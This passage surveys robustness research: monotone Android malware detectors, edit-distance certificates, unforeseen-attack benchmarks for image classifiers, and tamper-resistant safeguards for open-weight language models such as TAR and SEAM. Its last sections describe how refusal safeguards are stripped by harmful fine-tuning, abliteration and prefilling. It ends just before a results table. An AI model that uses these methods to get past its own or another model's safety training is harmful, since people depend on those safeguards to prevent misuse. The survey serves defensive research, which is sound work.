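Herzog and colleagues greatly reduced the cost of monotonicity with MalSets, a detector for Android apps. Many detectors work from a list of features fixed at training time, which is a serious limitation when 85% of the distinct features in later apps never appeared in the training year. MalSets uses a general text model to turn each feature's name into numbers, so it can also assess new features. A small network $\phi$ then gives each feature $s$ a value on each of 200 channels, and MalSets keeps only the highest value per channel. For an app with feature set $S$, the score is

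$$f(S) = b + \sum_{j} w_j \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

Adding a feature can't lower a maximum, so the score can't fall. Only the final weights $w_j$ need to be non-negative, which lets the network learn complicated patterns within each feature.

Herzog and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. F1 is a score that combines precision and recall.

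| Detector | F1 without attack | Evaded by additions (white-box) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision trees | 38.1% | 100% |
| Monotone decision trees | 23.9% | 0% |
| MalSets without the constraint on weights | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |

The monotone trees, which use Incer and colleagues' approach, score more than a third lower on F1 than the ordinary trees. MalSets scores a fifth lower than its own unconstrained version but still matches the ordinary trees. Much of its improvement over the monotone trees comes from using more features. With a fixed list of 10,000 features, 32% of the malicious apps had a harmless counterpart that any monotone detector has to score at least as high. With all features, this share fell to 3%.

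Herzog and colleagues tested five kinds of attack, and none got a detected app past MalSets. But all five only added content, and the paper leaves removal and obfuscation out of scope. It describes removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem. This may be difficult for Android apps, but the competition entrants had already managed something equivalent for Windows programs by hiding the features instead of removing them.

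### Certificates that count every edit

A wider threat model lets the attacker insert, delete or replace parts of a file but limits the number of edits. *AdaptDel* (2025) defines the edit distance from one sequence to another as the smallest number of permitted edits that turns the first into the second. If only insertions are permitted, this distance depends on which sequence comes first. An attacker can turn "cat" into "cart" with one insertion, but turning it back requires a deletion, which the wider model allows.

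*AdaptDel* certifies a classifier against all three kinds of edit by using random deletion alone. It is a form of randomised smoothing that randomly deletes parts of each copy of the input before the majority vote. Suppose each element disappears with probability $p$ and the correct answer wins a share $\mu$ of the votes on the original file. If an attacker inserts $r$ elements, all of them disappear from a given copy with probability $p^r$, and that copy then looks just as it would have without the attack. The correct answer therefore keeps at least $p^r\mu$ of the votes. Similar reasoning covers the other edits. With $p = 0.95$ and $\mu = 0.9$, the limits are:

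| Edit | The answer is safe while | Most edits certified |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | $p^r\mu > 1/2$ | 11 |
| Deletion | $1 - (1-\mu)/p^r > 1/2$ | 31 |
| Replacement | $\mu - 1 + p^r > 1/2$ | 9 |

Replacements are the hardest to certify because each one combines a deletion with an insertion. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also treats replacements as the worst case, and it treats insertions and deletions as opposites. It tries to reduce computation because the standard method in its comparison runs the model 2,000 times for each input.

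Other researchers have adapted certificates to malware. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) groups a program's features, then randomly drops some and adds noise to others before voting. It also lists earlier certificates for files with appended or overwritten bytes. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) measures changes to a PDF's object tree instead of counting bytes. It reports that training on attacked files drastically increased false positives in earlier work, and it keeps the permitted distance small to avoid this.

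An edit certificate covers kinds of change that a monotone detector's guarantee doesn't, but it covers far fewer changes. The certificate in the example above covers up to 11 insertions, while a monotone detector's guarantee covers any number. Packing can change nearly every byte in a file, which would exceed an edit budget of this size. Neither guarantee would have covered the winning competition entries.

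### Raising the attacker's cost

The designers of these detectors never claimed to stop every attacker. Incer and colleagues wanted to make evasion too expensive to be profitable. Fleshman and colleagues argue that attackers have no reason to try anything harder while padding works, so blocking padding forces them to use a more difficult method. Microsoft makes a similar point about monotone models, which attackers can evade only by removing malicious features.

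How much extra work such a detector creates for attackers depends on the easiest attack it doesn't stop. Fleshman and colleagues acknowledge that malware writers often pack their programs already. Those who do would need little or no extra work to get past a detector that reads only the file. Ceschin and colleagues automated their method, so after the initial work each new file took them little effort. For a skilled attacker, then, the extra work may be small and needed only once.

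The argument is stronger for detectors that also watch a program run. Packing hides code in the file, but the program must unpack itself before it can do damage. Many of Incer and colleagues' features came from watching programs run, including the files a program opened and the settings it changed. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same idea to a running log, where each new line can only raise the malice score. An attacker may respond with malware that behaves harmlessly while it is being watched, as Fleshman and colleagues point out, but that takes more work than padding a file.

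Packing a program to hide its code can also make detectors more likely to flag it. The LightGBM model flagged 67% of a random sample of unpacked malware. After Ceschin and colleagues packed the sample with a common tool, the model flagged 88%. But legitimate software companies use packers too, and when MRG Effitas packed the Windows calculator, some machine-learning detectors flagged it as malware. MRG Effitas recommends combining machine learning with traditional signatures and monitoring of running programs, which would make evasion harder but probably also cause more false alarms.

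## Image classifiers tested on attacks they were not trained for

Packing was already common when Fleshman and colleagues left it out of their threat model, but an image classifier may face attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Joint training covers only attacks that someone has listed. Testers can't use attacks that don't exist yet, but they can withhold some known attacks from the defenders and measure how well the finished model resists them. An attack is unforeseen in this sense if the defender didn't use it to design or train the model.

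### Building the attacks and choosing their size

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built the first version of ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests image classifiers on six held-back attacks. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rebuilt it in a revised paper with the same title, which includes nineteen attacks outside the Lp norms, eighteen of them new.

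Each attack is a formula that turns an image $x$ and a list of settings $\delta$ into an altered image:

$$x' = A(x, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

In the Snow attack, the settings control each snowflake's brightness. In Wood, they shape a pattern of rings over the picture, and in Elastic they control how far each part of the picture is stretched. The attacker uses PGD to find the settings that do the most harm. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the settings rather than the pixels, so a permitted change may be very large in every Lp norm. In one comparison, trying 1,000 random settings per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while following the gradient cut it to 7.2%.

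These budgets have no common unit. The largest size Kang and colleagues used was 2 for their JPEG attack, which alters the compressed form of an image, and 8,192 for Fog. To make the attacks comparable, they measured each one against networks trained to resist it. For attack $A$ at size $\varepsilon$, the adversarial training accuracy $\mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon)$ is the best accuracy that any such network reached. They then chose the test sizes as follows:

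1. The smallest size is the largest one that barely hurts a network trained against the attack, leaving it within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary network scores on unaltered images.
2. The largest size is the point at which even a network trained against the attack falls below 25%, or at which the images start to confuse people.
3. Between these limits, they doubled the size repeatedly and measured the ATA each time.
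4. They kept the six sizes whose ATA values were closest to those of the L∞ attack.

The score for a model against one attack, called unforeseen attack robustness (UAR), compares its accuracy at the six sizes with the ATA:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

A model with a score near 100 does about as well as one whose designer knew the attack in advance. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean of the scores on the six held-back attacks: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor (which covers the image with striped noise).

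OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the first version, warns that the range of sizes can determine which model looks better. The next table combines the real ATA values for Elastic with two invented models.

| Elastic size | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | UAR, two smallest sizes | UAR, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA | 85.9% | 83.2% | 78.1% | 75.6% | 57.0% | 22.5% | 100 | 100 |
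| Model A | 80% | 70% | 40% | 20% | 5% | 0% | 89 | 53 |
| Model B | 70% | 68% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 82 | 72 |

A tester who tried only the two smallest sizes would choose model A, which has almost no protection against larger ones. Kang and colleagues found a similar case in a real network trained against L2 attacks. It seemed to resist Elastic attacks well at small sizes, but tests at larger sizes showed that little of its robustness had carried over.

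### What L∞ training achieved

Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They trained each network against one of eight attacks at a single size. The table shows some of the results, with budgets in brightness steps out of 255.

| Training | Unaltered images | UAR against L∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
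| L∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Increasing the L∞ training budget up to 8 made the network more robust to the unforeseen attacks, but increasing it further made the network less robust to them. Going from a budget of 4 to 16 raised the score against L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the score against unforeseen attacks by nearly five points. A defender who tested only against L∞ attacks would conclude that the network with a budget of 16 was much safer.

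L2 training did better, and Kang and colleagues recommended it as the baseline for later work. Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice the computation and raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. Networks trained against a particular attack scored above 80 on it, and often above 90, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Some methods helped without adversarial training. For example, AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of harmless image edits, raised an ordinary network's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images.

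Kaufmann and colleagues changed the score as well as the attacks. They picked eight core attacks for the benchmark and left the other eleven for tuning defences and fuller tests. Their main score, unforeseen adversarial accuracy (UA2), is a model's average accuracy against the core attacks at a medium size. UA2 is simpler than UAR but uses only one size per attack, so they also defined versions for smaller and larger sizes. People identified 91.2% of the images attacked at the medium size, compared with 95.4% of the originals. The hardest attack for people was Glitch, which splits the image into bars and shifts their colours; they identified 80.2% of those images.

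The models did far worse than people. This table covers the full 1,000-class ImageNet, and the L∞ column gives accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255.

| Model | Unaltered images | L∞ (4/255) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained (5) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, L∞-trained (4/255) | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
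| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

With the older ResNet-50 design, L2 training again beat L∞ training. But the choice of network mattered more than the choice of norm. An L∞-trained vision transformer (ViT-base) scored almost twice as high as the L2-trained ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-V2-large, which had no adversarial training and no resistance to L∞ attacks, outscored both adversarially trained ResNets on unforeseen attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that ordinary progress in computer vision has brought some robustness to unforeseen attacks, but not to Lp attacks.

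The best score, from DINOv2, is doubtful. DINOv2 was trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images, but not to resist attacks. Under L∞ PGD, its accuracy fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% when the budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255, while the L∞-trained ResNet-50 fell from 46.8% to 23.9%. Such a small drop suggests gradient masking. When Kaufmann and colleagues attacked DINOv2 with methods from AutoAttack, its accuracy was 0.0% at all three budgets. The eight core attacks also rely on PGD, so stronger searches might lower its UA2 score too.

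The best scores were higher on CIFAR-10, where extra training data helped as much as a training method designed to resist several Lp attacks. That method learns which noise to train on and reached a UA2 of 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for ordinary L∞ training. An L∞-trained network with a thousand times more training images, produced by an image generator, reached 51.5% and was also more accurate on unaltered images (92.4% against 88.9%).

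### A distance meant to match human vision

A defender who can't list every attack could try to describe what the attacks have in common. Many leave a picture looking the same to a person, but Lp norms are a poor measure of that similarity. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the norm with LPIPS, a distance measure that other researchers had built from a neural network's internal activations. The idea is that pictures that look alike to people should produce similar activations.

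To calculate LPIPS, one runs both images through an image classifier, often an old network called AlexNet. At each position in each layer, the network produces a list of activations, and LPIPS rescales every such list to length 1. It then divides each layer by the square root of its number of positions, so that layers with many positions don't dominate. If $\phi(x)$ is the long list of rescaled activations from all the layers, the distance is

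$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

LPIPS responds to the pattern of features more than to their strength, because it rescales activations before comparing them. Suppose a layer has four positions with two activations each, and an attack changes the activations at one position from (3, 4) to (4, 3). These rescale to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their squared distance is 0.08. Averaged over the four positions, this is 0.02, so if nothing else changes, the LPIPS distance is the square root, about 0.14. If the attack instead doubled the activations to (6, 8), the rescaled values would stay the same and the distance would be zero.

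Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with this distance in place of an Lp norm:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x', x) \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

The inner search is harder than usual because a neural network defines the boundary of the attack space. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest method, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), raises the loss while subtracting a penalty whenever the image goes beyond the LPIPS limit. For training, they used a faster version that skips some of the tuning and doesn't always stay inside the limit. The network that measures distance can be a separate one, such as AlexNet, or the classifier being trained, in which case the measured distance between two images changes as the classifier learns.

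PAT was tested on attacks not used in its training: L∞, L2, recolouring, a spatial attack that shifts pixels slightly, and, on ImageNet-100 only, JPEG. Union accuracy measures accuracy against all of these attacks combined, and the last column gives accuracy under LPA.

| Training (ImageNet-100) | Unaltered images | Union accuracy | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
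| One of the five attacks at random each time | 78.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| PAT, distance from the classifier itself | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

PAT more than doubled the best union accuracy of the other methods, probably because attacks that people find about equally noticeable have similar LPIPS distances but widely different L2 and L∞ distances. An L∞ budget large enough to include every attack would be too large to train with, but a moderate LPIPS budget includes most of them.

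The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10. PAT with AlexNet reached a union accuracy of 27.8%, compared with 21.4% for joint training on all four attacks with the max strategy, and took a quarter of the time to train. But its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.6%, against 84.0% for joint training. The other form of PAT kept 82.4% accuracy on unaltered images, but its union accuracy was 21.9%, about the same as joint training. PAT was also less effective against familiar attacks than training on them directly. The AlexNet version scored 28.7% under L∞ attack, while a network trained for that attack scored 49.0%.

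### Doubts about the learned distance

LPIPS is useful only if it matches human judgment. Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two images were the same. They then averaged the LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, over the images from each attack at each attack size. These averages correlated with how often people saw a difference ($r = 0.94$), much more strongly than L2 distance did.

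That result supports using LPIPS to compare kinds of attack, but it is weaker evidence about single images. LPIPS can be right on average and still be badly wrong for some images, which an attacker can search for. LPA searches for images that fool the classifier, not for pairs that are close under LPIPS but look different to people. Jacobsen and colleagues had already found such pairs when closeness is measured by an ordinary network's final scores. LPIPS also compares earlier layers, which should make such pairs harder to find, but nobody has proved that they don't exist.

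PAT was also vulnerable to attacks within the space it was trained to resist. The AlexNet version was trained on CIFAR-10 with an LPIPS budget of 1, but LPA with a budget of 0.5 cut its accuracy to 9.8%. The best ImageNet-100 network was only 2.4% accurate under LPA. The low-compute search used in training probably missed many of the most harmful images, and the attack space may be too large for current networks to handle.

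The five test attacks were also closer to PAT's training than the word "unforeseen" suggests. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the LPIPS attack was the strongest one tested and contained a large part of the others. Training with PAT may therefore have prepared classifiers for most of them without targeting them explicitly. PAT's threat model, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, excludes changes that people notice but consider harmless, such as a sticker on a road sign.

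ImageNet-UA is a more independent test because its attacks include visible snow and coloured shapes. On a 100-class version, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 score of 26.2% for PAT. The best network trained on an Lp norm scored 25.0% in their table and 22.6% in their text. PAT still led, but by one to four points rather than the twofold margin in its designers' tests. The comparison is rough because UA2 averages over attacks and union accuracy doesn't. Even so, much of PAT's apparent advantage seems to depend on the choice of attacks.

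### When robustness carries over to a stronger attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal tried to explain why robustness sometimes transfers. They define an unforeseen attacker more strictly than Kang and colleagues do: the defender trains against an attack space $S$, and the real attacker has a larger space $T$ that contains $S$. They ask how much larger the loss can be under $T$ than under $S$.

They split the classifier into a part $h$ that turns an image into features and a part $g$ that turns features into an answer. The variation of $h$ over an attack space $N$ is the greatest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images:

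$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2\right].$$

If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $\sigma$, and the loss never changes more than $\rho$ times as fast as the answer, then

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h, T),$$

where $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the average worst losses under the two attack spaces. The argument is short. Take the most harmful version of an image in $S$ and the most harmful one in $T$. Both lie in $T$, so their features differ by no more than the greatest distance in the definition. The rest of the classifier can enlarge that difference by at most $\sigma$, and the loss by at most $\rho$.

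The defender can't measure $V(h, T)$ because he doesn't know $T$. Dai and colleagues ask when a small variation under the training attack guarantees a small one under the unknown attack. They call a rule that converts one into the other an expansion function. Sometimes no such function exists. For example, if the training attack alters only the left half of a picture, a network could ignore that half while its output changes sharply with every change to the right half. Its variation under the training attack would be zero, and the defender would learn nothing about how it handles changes to the right half.

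For linear feature extractors, Dai and colleagues proved that an expansion function exists between Lp attacks, provided the extractor doesn't stretch some directions much more than others. An Lp ball includes changes in every direction, so if a linear extractor's features vary little over one ball, they can't vary greatly over another of similar size. Dai and colleagues have no proof for neural networks, but they measured variation at 315 points during the training of 15 networks on CIFAR-10. When the L∞ budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255, variation grew by a factor of at most 1.72. For networks trained with an L2 budget of 0.5, adding L∞ changes of 8/255 multiplied variation by up to 16. They describe these factors as relatively small, though 16 seems large, and a new network might exceed any of them.

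The theory suggests adding the variation under the training attack to the training loss, weighted by a number $\lambda$:

$$\min_f\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \ell(f(x'), y_i) \;+\; \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2\right].$$

Variation regularisation (VR) adds a term that penalises a network if two altered versions of the same image produce different features, even if the network classifies both correctly. In most of the experiments, the feature extractor $h$ was the whole network, so the features were the class scores.

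The table shows how VR changed accuracy. In the spatial column, the attacker could use either the training attack or the spatial attack on each image. The last column also includes recolouring and Lp changes larger than those used in training. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | VR | Unaltered images | Training attack | With spatial attack | With all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
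| L2, CIFAR-10 | No | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | No | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| L∞, ImageNette | No | 80.6% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 25.7% |
| L∞, ImageNette | Yes | 78.0% | 50.8% | 42.4% | 31.8% |

VR improved accuracy under the spatial attack, which was not used in training, and hardly changed accuracy under the attack that was. But it lowered accuracy on unaltered images, by almost ten points for the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network and by 13 for a wider network. Union accuracy was still low, since an attacker with all the methods could fool the best CIFAR-10 network in this table on seven of every eight images. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be too loose to predict the loss, so the experiments are better evidence for VR than the theory is. With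 a large training budget, the penalty could also make a network insensitive to changes that should affect its output.

Adding VR to PAT raised accuracy under LPA from 9.8% to 30.8% on CIFAR-10, at the same LPIPS budget. Union accuracy against the four other attacks rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%. With half the training budget, VR raised union accuracy much more, from 2.1% to 24.9%. Dai and colleagues found that adding VR generally preserved PAT's accuracy on unaltered images. In Kaufmann and colleagues' test on ImageNet-100, however, that accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.4%, while UA2 rose from 26.2% to 29.5%.

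### Sixteen defences and 180 attacks

By 2022 each group was testing its own defence on its own small set of attacks, which made the results hard to compare. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended models against 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each). The types included Lp changes, recolouring, spatial and elastic distortion, JPEG and LPIPS attacks.

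Dai and colleagues classify defenders by how much they know about the attacks used in testing. A defender with full knowledge trains on all of those attacks, as in joint training against several norms. One with partial knowledge has seen some of them. One with no knowledge has prepared for entirely different attacks, for example faint noise when the test uses stickers. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for image classification, because an attacker can always use published attacks as well as new ones.

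Their main score, the competitiveness ratio, resembles UAR. For each attack $P$ in the test set $K$, it divides the model's accuracy by the best accuracy known for that attack, which they estimate by adversarial training. One version takes the average and the other takes the worst case:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h, P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_{P \in K} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h, P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

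If a model scores 56% on an attack where 70% is possible and 3% on another where 60% is possible, its ratios are 80% and 5%. Their average is 42.5%, and the worst case is 5%.

Another score, the stability constant, measures how abruptly accuracy drops when an attack becomes slightly stronger than those used in training. If accuracy falls from 60% to 55% as the L2 budget grows from 0.50 to 0.51, the constant is at least 0.05/0.01 = 5. If accuracy falls only to 59.8%, the ratio for that step is 0.2.

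Dai and colleagues found that the defences had made progress on average, but each of the 16 did worse than random guessing against its own worst attack. In *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024), the same group reports that the best model was 3.30% accurate on its worst attack.

The worst of the 180 attacks probably comes from the strongest sizes, where even a network trained for that attack might do badly. Unlike the competitiveness ratio, raw accuracy doesn't adjust for this. But an attacker can choose a strong attack, and one that works nearly every time is enough. The 2024 paper concludes that a single fixed model is unlikely to withstand every present and future attack, and proposes updating defences after release.

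## Open-weight safeguards that assume misuse requires fine-tuning

Updating a defence after release works only while the developer still controls the model. A company that offers a language model over the internet can screen requests, filter answers and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and edit the parameters, or weights. As *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, screening, filtering and account closures cannot constrain someone who has the weights, and the developer can't recall the copies, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the weights themselves.

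The usual safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples, easily undoes it. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples, costing under $0.20, were enough to break the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Two prominent attempts are TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model.

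### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied adversarial training to a model's parameters instead of its inputs. They assume an attacker with full access to the parameters but a computing budget limited to perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. They say they consider only attackers who fine-tune the model, not those who trick it through its prompts.

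Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) works as follows:

1. The defender gives the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by scrambling its internal representations of hazardous text.
2. He fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. He measures how far the attack has succeeded.
4. He adjusts the original parameters so that the same attack would achieve less, while preserving the model's ordinary abilities.
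5. He repeats steps 2 to 4 with other simulated attacks.

With $A(\theta)$ for the parameters after a simulated attack $A$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\,L_{\text{ret}}(\theta).$$

The penalty $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attack has worked, and $L_{\text{ret}}$ is high when the model handles harmless text worse than before. The two $\lambda$ values set their weights. Calculating how each original parameter affects the result of a whole attack would be impractical, so Tamirisa and colleagues compute the gradient at the attacked parameters and apply it to the original ones.

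When $L_{\text{TR}}$ rewarded a high training loss for the attacker, the model learned to make that loss jump in the first few steps, but it soon fell again. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding the model for being uncertain after the simulated attack, with its next-word predictions on hazardous text spread as evenly as possible over its vocabulary. A second version of TAR protects refusals instead of restricting knowledge, and its penalty is low if the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

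They tested the first version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Guessing would score 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge. The post-attack scores are averages over up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, attacked | TAR, before attack | TAR, attacked | Other subjects, no safeguard | Other subjects, TAR |
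|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Fine-tuning restored most of what RMU had removed, but with TAR the scores stayed much closer to guessing. TAR also lowered scores in other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. The refusal version of TAR was far less effective. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The model's score on a conversation test also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

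### SEAM: a model that harmful training damages

Wang and colleagues took a different approach with SEAM, a "self-destructive language model". An attacker can fine-tune the model, but doing so is meant to ruin it.

Let $H(\theta)$ be the model's loss on harmful answers and $R(\theta)$ its loss on refusals of the same requests. Let $g_H$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_U$ the gradient of the loss on useful ones. The objective is

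$$\min_\theta\; -\log H(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta \cos(g_H, g_U).$$

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, so that an attacker needs more steps to bring them back. The second teaches the model to refuse. The third, weighted like the second by a constant, pushes the two gradients in opposite directions. Harmful fine-tuning with a small step size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_H$, which changes the loss on useful answers by approximately

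$$-\eta\,\|g_H\|\,\|g_U\|\cos(g_H, g_U).$$

If the gradients of the harmful and useful losses both have length 2, the cosine between them is −0.5 and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, one step of the attacker's training lowers the harmful loss by about 0.4 and raises the useful loss by about 0.2. The more the attacker trains, the worse the model should become at everything else. Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives for billions of parameters, so Wang and colleagues estimate the cosine's gradient by comparing loss gradients at slightly shifted parameters.

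On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, SEAM lowered the average score on four general tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the protected model could still learn ordinary tasks. The next table shows the results of fine-tuning on kinds of harm that Wang and colleagues had left out of SEAM's training. Its harmfulness scores are average ratings from an automatic classifier.

| Fine-tuning attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general tests | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general tests |
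|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Second | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| Third | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Fourth | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Strongest | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The two gradients seem to behave as the formula predicts. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, attacks hardly affected the general scores. They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%, and they report that no attack in their main comparison met both conditions. But the weakest attack in this table narrowly succeeded by that standard.

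### The same kind of attack with different settings

Fine-tuning was a greater threat to these safeguards than their first tests suggested. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined TAR and RepNoise, an earlier method that pushes a model's representations of harmful text towards random noise. They used only the kind of attacker that each method claimed to stop, so their results concern weak testing rather than an overly narrow threat model.

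One evaluation of RepNoise repeated the designers' own attack five times at each strength, using the same model, code and data but shuffling the order of the training examples. At two strengths, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. Shuffling also weakened TAR. Results could also change greatly with different training software, slightly different fine-tuning settings or a small change in the format of the test questions.

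Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that TAR's results varied with the shuffling order and traced the original result to a software bug. The orders used in testing had all appeared in training, which made the test too easy. After they fixed the bug, TAR's protection was consistent for 500 steps of fine-tuning but varied at 1,000. The first version of their paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, and the revised abstract claims hundreds. They also found harmful material in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, which had made the first TAR model vulnerable to changes in the prompt. They report that retraining on cleaned data removed this weakness.

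Their other reply is that a defender can patch TAR. One attack had beaten an early version, raising its accuracy on biosecurity questions to 58.7%. After they added a short form of that attack to training, the figure fell to 29.7%. This is good evidence that TAR can learn to resist a known attack, but it also suggests the protection depends heavily on which attacks the defender thought to include.

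Wang and colleagues treat the findings of Qi and colleagues as an argument for SEAM. They argue that earlier safeguards slow an attacker down but leave a gradient that still leads to harmful behaviour, so the attacker can succeed by training harder. Under SEAM, training harder should only damage the model more.

Qi and colleagues accept that some such safeguards may still make attacks harder, but they recommend narrower claims, like the rating of a household safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover a burglar who knows the combination.

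### Knowledge the model already has

Someone who wants harmful answers may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that TAR and SEAM rest on an unstated assumption that a model learns harmful behaviour through fine-tuning. A model may already have learned much of what an attacker wants from the enormous amount of text it was originally trained on. The undefended model in Tamirisa and colleagues' experiment answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly before any attack. Refusal training teaches such a model to decline, which changes it much less than making it forget what it knows.

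TAR and SEAM are both built around fine-tuning as the means of attack. SEAM's central mechanism depends on it completely, because opposing gradients do no damage unless someone trains the model along one of them. It is a little unfair, though, to say the defenders believed that misuse requires fine-tuning. Both papers describe fine-tuning as a way to strip out safeguards, and TAR's main version is meant to remove hazardous knowledge.

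Kuo and colleagues tested two well-known attacks that involve no training. Abliteration removes a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with refusing. Prefilling supplies the start of the model's answer so that it continues from there instead of declining. Abliteration edits the parameters, so it fits TAR's general definition of tampering, but Tamirisa and colleagues restricted their claims to fine-tuning and listed other forms of tampering as future work.

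The table gives attack success rates on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three sets of harmful requests. An automatic judge classified each answer as harmful or not.

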